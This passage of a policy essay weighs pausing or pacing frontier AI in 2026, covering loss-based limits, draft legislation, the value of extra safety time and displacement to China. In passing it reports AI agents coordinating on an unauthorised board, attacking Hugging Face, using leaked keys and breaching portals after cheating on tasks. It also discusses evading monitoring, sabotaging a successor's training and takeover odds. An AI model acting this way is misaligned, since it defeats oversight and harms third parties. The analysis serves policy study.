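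*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a deeper objection. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, whereas nobody has shown that one point on an AI index is always the same amount of improvement. An apparent acceleration may therefore come partly from how the index is built. A regulator could still use such an index to define a checkpoint, which only requires ranking systems from weaker to stronger, but a limit on points per year requires every point to represent the same amount of improvement.

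*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers test it on text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. At a loss of 0.69 the perplexity is 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

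Pachocki also proposes a checkpoint, triggered mainly by loss. He expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One example he gives of such a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

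Companies cannot directly compare their figures, though. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.69 and seems to be inside Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a third party could easily prepare a shared test.

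In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

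The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, points to a third model in Anthropic's figures, GPT-4.5. Its loss was 0.876, lower than the other two models' roughly 0.90, but its capability score was only 137. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for exploiting flaws in its scoring, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. According to 极客慢生活, he wants pacing to consider several measures, including a model's tendency to evade monitoring and its capability after all its training.

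A limit on compute alone would also have problems. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, although they consider other pacing rules better. They note that a company could cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also think that existing pre-trained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone, in which case a limit on loss would come too late to prevent recursive self-improvement.

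### The SAFE AI Act draft

The proposal in Congress that comes closest to limiting the pace of AI progress is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

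The draft would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement and let the government set limits that companies might be unable to agree on among themselves. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, well after the period that worried Amodei in September. The regulator would also have to settle how to measure capability growth.

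Anthropic's own draft bill is much narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a text the company showed to lawmakers in October. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic said the bill followed proposals it had been making since June, so it predates Amodei's call to slow down. The government could block individual models, but companies could still improve their models as fast as they liked below that threshold.

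### Reactions in the United States

Several heads of rival companies supported Amodei's call, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who backed it the same weekend, and Demis Hassabis. Their support required little of them at that stage, because nobody had proposed a specific limit for their companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the idea.

The White House did not want to organise a slowdown. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, told companies that wanted to slow down to do so on their own. The employees who signed the July statement had asked for government help because competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone.

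On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which would give companies more compute to develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

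Amodei's final step fared worse. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though a summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### What companies did after September

Companies released more information about their work. On 17 September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" and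 could be important in a future pacing effort. Anthropic also planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced a pilot with OpenAI to work towards embedded evaluations.

AI companies continued to release new models. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, followed its September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 9 November, two months after its chief executive called for slower progress, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. This was about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

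OpenAI's loss data show no slowdown either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that the steep part runs from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and that an unreleased internal model scored better still. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

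METR's broader tests support the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and found them increasingly hard to measure.

By early December, no leading developer had announced a binding limit on its own pace, and the companies had not agreed on a common one. But about ten weeks is a short time to look for a slowdown, and companies had probably begun work on the autumn's models before Amodei published his essay. A company could also have slowed its research without any visible effect on releases until 2027.

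## Whether extra time makes AI safer

The main argument for a halt, that safety researchers need more time, has four premises:

1. Safety work takes time.
2. The risk falls if researchers do more of this work before AI systems gain a dangerous capability.
3. A halt delays that capability and so provides the time.
4. People would use the time well.

Carlsmith thinks critics often fail to face this argument directly. He writes that if a critic accepts that in some realistic situations humanity survives only by holding AI back, but still opposes doing so, the critic's position in those situations amounts to "our plan is to die". This won't persuade anyone who considers such situations far-fetched.

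Hardly anyone disputes that safety work takes time. The disagreement starts with whether researchers are short of time or short of models worth studying.

### Time or stronger models

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the September 2023 forum debate, argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they watch it fail, correct it and try again. Belrose thought models at GPT-4's level were already fairly well aligned, so a pause at that level would have given researchers little to correct.

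Belrose doubted that alignment research could do well while capabilities stood still, and cited the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, later judged that its efforts had failed, and Belrose thought some theories from that time had misled the whole field. Later advances, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, came from work on real language models and often made those models more capable too.

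The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because stronger models aren't the only possible reason for the field's progress since then. The field was tiny and has since gained many more people and much more money. A pause in 2023 would also have left researchers with GPT-4, which was far better to study than anything they had in 2019.

But researchers have since found problems in stronger models that they could not have studied in a 2023 chatbot like GPT-4, such as large-scale coordination between agents. Tech Times UK reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

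The incident also counts against Belrose's optimism about training. Belrose expected training to remove harmful plans, because the algorithm can adjust every weight and a secret plan to hurt people does not help a model earn good ratings. But cheating can help a model score well, so training can strengthen it. OpenAI reported that its models had repeatedly cheated to complete tasks, and that this behaviour led to the breakout.

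Amodei agrees with Belrose that a pause made little sense in 2023, but he disagrees about 2026. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

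A developer could repeat the bacteria argument every year, saying in 2029, for example, that the models of 2026 were too primitive to teach anyone much. To answer this, Amodei has to argue that models recently crossed a threshold. The abilities he lists are real, and earlier models lacked them, but whether they are enough depends on how different a superintelligence would be from current models. Lifland writes that he and his colleagues do not think the field is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research.

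There is little direct evidence on whether extra time makes AI safer. Since 2023 researchers have gained both time and stronger models, so it is unclear which helped more. A proper test would give one team two extra years with an old model and another team a much shorter time with a new model, then compare how well their methods controlled a third model that neither had seen. The result would matter only if the third model resembled the dangerous ones. The incidents of 2026 show that stronger models reveal new problems, but finding a problem is only part of the work, and researchers could keep studying those models during a halt that began now.

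### How much time a slowdown buys

Halting one activity for six weeks delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because companies can make progress on everything else in the meantime. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay from several measures. In one case, a company postpones a pre-training run by six weeks but continues its other research, and dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. Lifland considers this estimate slightly too low.

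In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Lifland assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. In the forecasting model, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Amodei committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. If that version stayed in force throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

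A limit on compute might provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a rule that lets companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that if the rule began in January 2027, it would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The intelligence explosion is the burst of very fast progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up more durable restrictions.

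All these estimates come from members of one group, which expects AI to greatly speed up AI research. If AI helps less than they expect, a rule against using it for research will gain less time. Also, a country that slows down alone can keep doing so only while its lead lasts.

### What the time would be for

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster whom Sanders had quoted when calling for an immediate pause in September, responded by asking, "Pause to do what?" Patel thought pausing then would increase the risk of an AI takeover, though he accepted that it might be important to pause at some point. He would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, to make sure people could monitor the AIs about to start it, and that those AIs were robustly aligned and able to align their successors. He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain, partly because computing infrastructure would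 keep accumulating.

Patel therefore objects to pausing without a purpose or too early. But his conditions are hard to meet. An AI good enough to align a more capable successor is probably also good enough to sabotage that successor's training. Anyone relying on its help would first have to establish that it was trustworthy, which is much of the problem the pause is supposed to solve.

Carlsmith's main answer to Patel's question is also alignment research, with AI doing much or all of it. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so if alignment is hard and they have to solve it without AI's help, they will need a very long halt. AI could do the research much faster, provided the rules still allowed capable models and enough chips.

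Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's geniuses can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the methods and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of biological brains. Copying a human brain into software would remove that speed limit, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Either plan needs a far longer halt than most politicians and companies have discussed.

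Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in an interview that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the company that built it would then be unable to slow down even if it saw its models going wrong.

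Security is probably the best answer to Patel's question, because its value does not depend on anyone solving alignment. Engineers already know many ways to protect a network, and outsiders can test the result by trying to break in. But Westover (2026) notes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that more capable AI might help companies secure their systems, so there is some case for continuing until it can and pausing then.

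It is less clear whether extra time would help with alignment. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. So even if researchers used a halt well, they might still not know when it was safe to end it.

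### When to slow down

In August the AI Futures Project argued that time gained late in an intelligence explosion is worth much more than time gained early, because by then moving too quickly is more dangerous and the AIs can do more of the work on alignment and governance. On this argument, a country that can delay for only a few months would do best to wait until late in the intelligence explosion to do so.

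A later pause helps only if it starts in time. Suppose only one month-long pause is possible, and a month's delay just before the danger is worth ten months' delay today. Waiting is then better if the chance of actually stopping at the right moment is above 10%. People who favour waiting usually assume that this chance is high, while those who want to pause now tend to think it is low, or that an early pause would raise it.

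Westover compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. The AI Futures Project worried that a government might change its mind before the time came, or that not everyone would agree AI had reached the chosen milestone until it had already passed more dangerous ones. Westover also thinks a company that slows down now, at real sacrifice, gives its rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that promises to stop later.

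Katja Grace, who has long studied expert opinion on AI, argues in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, rather than use up one of a fixed number of pauses. Grace thinks many people withhold support because they believe a pause is impossible, and that one success would change their minds and leave behind the means to do it again. One reader of the essay countered that some people became more hostile to emergency measures after the COVID-19 pandemic. Another put the chance of an early pause helping at about 50-50, fearing that if it came too early and achieved little that people could see, it would discredit the next one.

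Other readers questioned whether a halt would take long to impose. They thought the US government could order the big companies to stop very quickly and work out the details later, and cited its quick restrictions on access to Anthropic's models that summer. A lasting international arrangement would take much longer to negotiate, so the case for acting early is stronger for a treaty than for an emergency halt in one country.

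In August, members of the AI Futures team disagreed about whether to start a pause immediately. Some thought doing so was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good, partly because their forecasts of when AI would automate software engineering differed. Starting early would mostly delay that milestone and do less to lengthen the dangerous period after it. It might also use up part of the American lead over China. But because American companies had poor security, racing ahead could give China more capable models to steal. By December, the group favored pausing as soon as possible.

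Researchers still disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion could happen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of one before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, the other researcher in the debate, puts it at around 20%. Both thought the situation was urgent whichever estimate was right. Even a 20% chance is too high for a government to wait until the danger is obvious to prepare, since a treaty alone could take years.

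In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) goes further and argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much restriction. Grace thinks there is little risk that people would never restart AI development. Anyone who gives more weight to that risk, or to the benefits lost during a halt, has more reason to wait before halting development.

### How far the risk might fall

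The AI Futures Project uses illustrative numbers to show the benefit of slowing down. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at virtually all mental work, and that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. It also supposes that, with a cap on assessed risk, the United States could reduce that chance to around 40% and still stay ahead of China.

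The project translates the 40% into an average takeover risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies. Over 17 months, that makes 3 × 17 = 51 monthly risks. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a takeover throughout is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of a takeover.

By the same arithmetic, three companies without a cap would each have to run a risk of about 2.5% a month to reach 75% in 18 months, so the cap would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

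The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the companies' risks were perfectly correlated, so that either all failed or none did, 17 months at a 1% monthly risk would give a total risk of about 16% rather than 40%. If pacing stretched the dangerous period to three years and each company still ran a 1% monthly risk, the total would rise to 66%. To stay at 40% over three years, each company would have to keep its risk below about 0.5% a month. Slowing down helps only if the extra safety work reduces the monthly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the dangerous period.

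These numbers are judgements, because no AI takeover has ever happened and there is no frequency to measure. The project also says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would improve and how hard alignment is. Other estimates use different periods and conditions. Christiano thinks the risk of takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers move at full speed without precautions that would slow them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's message as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers go as fast as they can.

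A delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI faster than other risks accumulate. Carlsmith assumes that, without superintelligence, about 0.75% of people die each year and humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of some other existential catastrophe. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both, he calculates that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, because researchers would do the easiest and most valuable work first.

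If the AI Futures Project's figures are right, the fall in risk of 35 percentage points would justify even a ten-year delay. But if someone puts the total risk at 4% and expects a one-year halt to remove only a fiftieth of it, their estimated reduction is 0.08 percentage points, which is below even Carlsmith's lower threshold.

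## Whether a halt moves development to other countries and companies

A halt makes AI safer only if it delays whoever would otherwise build dangerous AI first. Critics doubt that it would, because they expect other developers to carry on and to pick up the customers, chips and researchers that the restrained developer gives up. If those developers are less careful, or would put AI to worse uses, the halt could make AI more dangerous.

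In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued in January 2026 that if every company in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He thought nobody could persuade them to stop, because AI had too much economic and military value and a ban would be too hard to enforce. He also argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will "nearly as fast".

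People disagree about whether China would refuse to stop. If it continued at its old pace while the United States halted, the world as a whole would develop AI more slowly, so the halt would not have displaced development to China. The halt would backfire only if it caused other developers to speed up, or if it mattered a great deal that they got ahead.

### Where the work could go

Development could move to rival countries or to rival companies in the same country. It could also move with researchers who change employers, or continue in hidden projects. In 2023, Belrose expected all of these to happen if a few Western countries paused without the rest of the world.

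Belrose thought governments outside the pause would promote AI investment to get ahead during it. That investment helps only if it can buy chips, and American export controls limit China's supply. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Chinese developers have world-class researchers and mainly lack compute. Extra funding from Beijing would therefore achieve less than the same sum in a country that could buy chips freely.

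Rivals at home matter most when one company halts alone. Its customers can switch to a competitor, and its competitors can hire its staff. A national law would bind those competitors too, though Belrose expected some to find loopholes. For example, if a rule restricted models by their number of weights, a company could train a smaller model that used its weights more efficiently.

Belrose also predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps by working remotely. Their knowledge might help those companies more than their labour would. China, for example, already has skilled researchers but is short of chips, and better algorithms would help it get more out of the chips it has.

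Belrose expected illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to rent training hardware abroad and to take less care over safety than legal ones. Inspectors who count chips at home would miss the rented hardware, so they would need foreign data centres to check who their customers were and what those customers were training.

### When displacement outweighs the benefit

Suppose a share *L* of the development stopped by a halt reappears elsewhere, and each unit of it carries *k* times the risk it would have carried at home. The displaced development then carries *L* × *k* times the risk that the halt removed, so the halt lowers total risk only if *L* × *k* is below 1.

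Suppose, as an invented example, that the halted work carried 10 percentage points of risk and the developers who replace it are 1.5 times as dangerous (*k* = 1.5). If 40% of the work reappears, *L* × *k* is 0.6 and the risk falls to 6 points. If 80% reappears, *L* × *k* is 1.2 and the risk rises to 12 points. The halt breaks even when two-thirds of the work reappears.

Only extra development counts towards *L*. Whatever China would have done anyway is left out, because it happens with or without the halt. This is a weakness of the test, because the same Chinese project may be more dangerous if it comes first. Carlsmith gives an example of this with two rival countries, in which the risk rises from 50% to 60% if the careful one halts. The example fits the test only if the unit of development is the first superintelligence. The rival then replaces all of the halted development, so *L* is 1,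 *k* is 60/50, and the halt raises the risk by a fifth.

For a single company, Amodei's "nearly as fast" implies an *L* close to 1. If its competitors are about as careful as it is, *k* is also close to 1, and the risk changes very little if the company halts alone. A halt matters much more if the company is unusually careful or reckless.

### Whether the other developers are more dangerous

For China, the clearest evidence on *k* concerns misuse. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese developers also often publish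 their weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

These figures measure compliance in one test, not harm, so they don't mean that Chinese development is twelve times as dangerous. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on their chips. It acknowledges that more Chinese researchers now worry about safety, and that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models private.

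The public record on loss of control looks worse for the United States than for China. Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that over the summer, besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. American models may have caused such incidents first because they are more capable, and Chinese companies might not report theirs. Still, none of this evidence shows that an American superintelligence would be much easier to control than a Chinese one.

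The case for a high *k* therefore depends largely on what a government would do with AI that it did control. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. In November Amodei said he rejected a pause partly because of the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. That is a hard question for anyone who fears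 both a Chinese lead and a loss of control, because it matters less who builds a superintelligence if nobody is likely to be able to control it.

Some of the people who warn about China have a commercial interest in the outcome. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. These warnings may still be right, but the commercial interest behind them is a reason to look for independent evidence.

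### What followers take from the leader

*L* has been positive so far, but it would be negative if a halt also slowed development elsewhere. This could happen because followers can distil the leader's models, copy its published methods or steal its secrets. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If *L* were −0.2 and *k* were 1.5, again as an illustration, the risk would fall by 13 points instead of 10.

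Distillation seems to happen on a large scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

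A similar link exists between companies in one country. Amodei has long argued that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry because others copy its good practices, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company halted, it would lose some influence over how carefully its rivals worked, which might raise *k*. Its rivals would also no longer have an advancing leader to keep up with, which might lower *L*.

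The sign of *L* could change during a long halt. At first, followers would hardly slow down, because they could keep copying models already on sale. As they approached the leader's old level, they would slow down because they would have less to copy and more to discover for themselves. Over a decade, however, governments outside the halt could build up their own laboratories and attract researchers. A negative *L* is therefore more plausible for a halt of a year or two than for a very long one.

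### How far behind China is

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China in AI capabilities by about four to eight months. It estimated that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because so much Chinese progress depends on American models and algorithms.

These two figures imply a rough value for *L*. With a steady lag, China advances at the same pace as the United States. If it then needed 12 months to make four to eight months' worth of progress, its pace would fall to between one-third and two-thirds of that. China would lose one-third to two-thirds of a month's progress for every month that the United States gave up, so *L* would be between about −0.3 and −0.7. The 12-month figure is the project's judgement, not a derived result, and it covers only the period before China catches up.

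Other estimates of the present gap are similar. Anthropic wrote in May that American models were "at least several months ahead", but warned that such estimates are uncertain. In late October, Parrack put the lead in research at a few months. The sources differ mainly on what would happen after a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is about what one would expect if China did not slow down at all. All of these sources support policies to which the size of the gap is relevant, and nobody can test the one-year estimate against the six-month one without an actual halt.

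The gap in chips is much larger. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute and argues that this is the United States' real advantage. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Research speeds up by less than the increase in chips, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If both devote the same share of their chips to research, the American company could cut its research compute by about 70% and still match the Chinese company's pace. It could use the freed compute for safety, security or serving customers.

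Parrack also calculates what would happen if the two countries' models became equally capable. With nine units of compute to China's one, if China put half its chips into research and a single American research effort matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would be 15 to 1, and the United States could still run far more AI workers than China.

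This argument for pacing applies only partly to a halt. A company that does research with 30% of its usual compute can use its remaining chips to keep up, but one that stops research falls behind however many chips it owns, although the chips would help it recover afterwards. Parrack also considers the objection that China could narrow the gap between individual Chinese and American developers by pooling its compute in one project while American companies compete with each other.

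Slowing down may also delay progress less than it appears to. Parrack says failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and even produce as much progress as rushing. If so, rivals would gain little from a modest slowdown. But Parrack's evidence comes from one company in one bad year, and a company that slowed down could still have accidents.

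### Weak security

If China can steal the best American model soon after its developer finishes it, the American lead is what Parrack calls "functionally illusory". Parrack cites a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, to support the view that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. In these conditions, a halt gives up less than it seems to. The AI Futures Project thinks that if American companies slowed down to improve their security quickly, they might have a larger lead by the time AI surpassed human ability.

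But the same weakness shortens the halt. Thieves could steal the leader's best model in the first week, and the country would lose the lead it had planned to use up slowly. A halt that allows companies to neglect security could therefore be worse than no halt.

Pausing development to improve security shortens a company's lead but makes it less likely to lose that lead to theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is six months ahead and could pause for three months while its rival continued at the same pace. If the chance of a theft that wiped out the remaining three-month lead were then 10%, the company would keep an average lead of 2.7 months. If it instead kept going with poor security, a 55% chance of such a theft would leave it with the same average lead. Above 55%, it is better off pausing. If the rival also slowed down because it had nothing new to copy, pausing would be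 the better choice at a lower chance of theft.

### The lead as a limit on slowing down

In January Amodei proposed that democracies deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thought would slow those countries by a few years. In his view, democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and still move fast enough to beat them comfortably.

By September Amodei wanted a more deliberate slowdown, but he still made it conditional on the American lead over authoritarian countries. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports his view that the size of this lead limits how far democracies can slow down among themselves. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible by cutting off chip sales and cracking down on smuggling, remote access to data centres, distillation and the theft of weights.

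The AI Futures Project accepts a similar limit and thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so without Chinese cooperation. To speed up again in time, the government would have to know how close China was, which it might not if Chinese companies kept their best models private.

Anthropic thinks that stricter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the same as the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. But he also wants to stay comfortably ahead, so he could not use the whole lead for a halt. And he could not count on Chinese companies slowing down much further during a halt, because the controls that produced the larger lead would already have stopped them from copying American models.

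## What happened when governments restricted AI and computing

No government has halted frontier AI development, so most estimates of displacement are guesses about what companies and countries would do. But four restrictions on other parts of AI and computing give some evidence. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. In June 2026, a US order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for nearly three weeks.

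### Chip sales to China

The US Commerce Department released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them and lists advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment among the items covered.

The rules have changed several times since. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to stay within the limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of it. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 too. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales of a stronger chip, the H200, possible. It limits shipments to China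 to half the volume that American customers receive.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. But American companies have also spent far more on AI, so China's share might be small even without the export controls.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted sales of H200 chips to China, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. The second range is wide partly because nobody knows how many American chips Chinese companies would buy.

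The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Feith, of the Hudson Institute think tank, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly acknowledged a shortage of compute. Yet their best models are only months behind the American ones. Distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small. The controls seem to have limited the quality of China's best models less than the amount of AI it can train and run, though nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted.

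### Smuggled and rented chips

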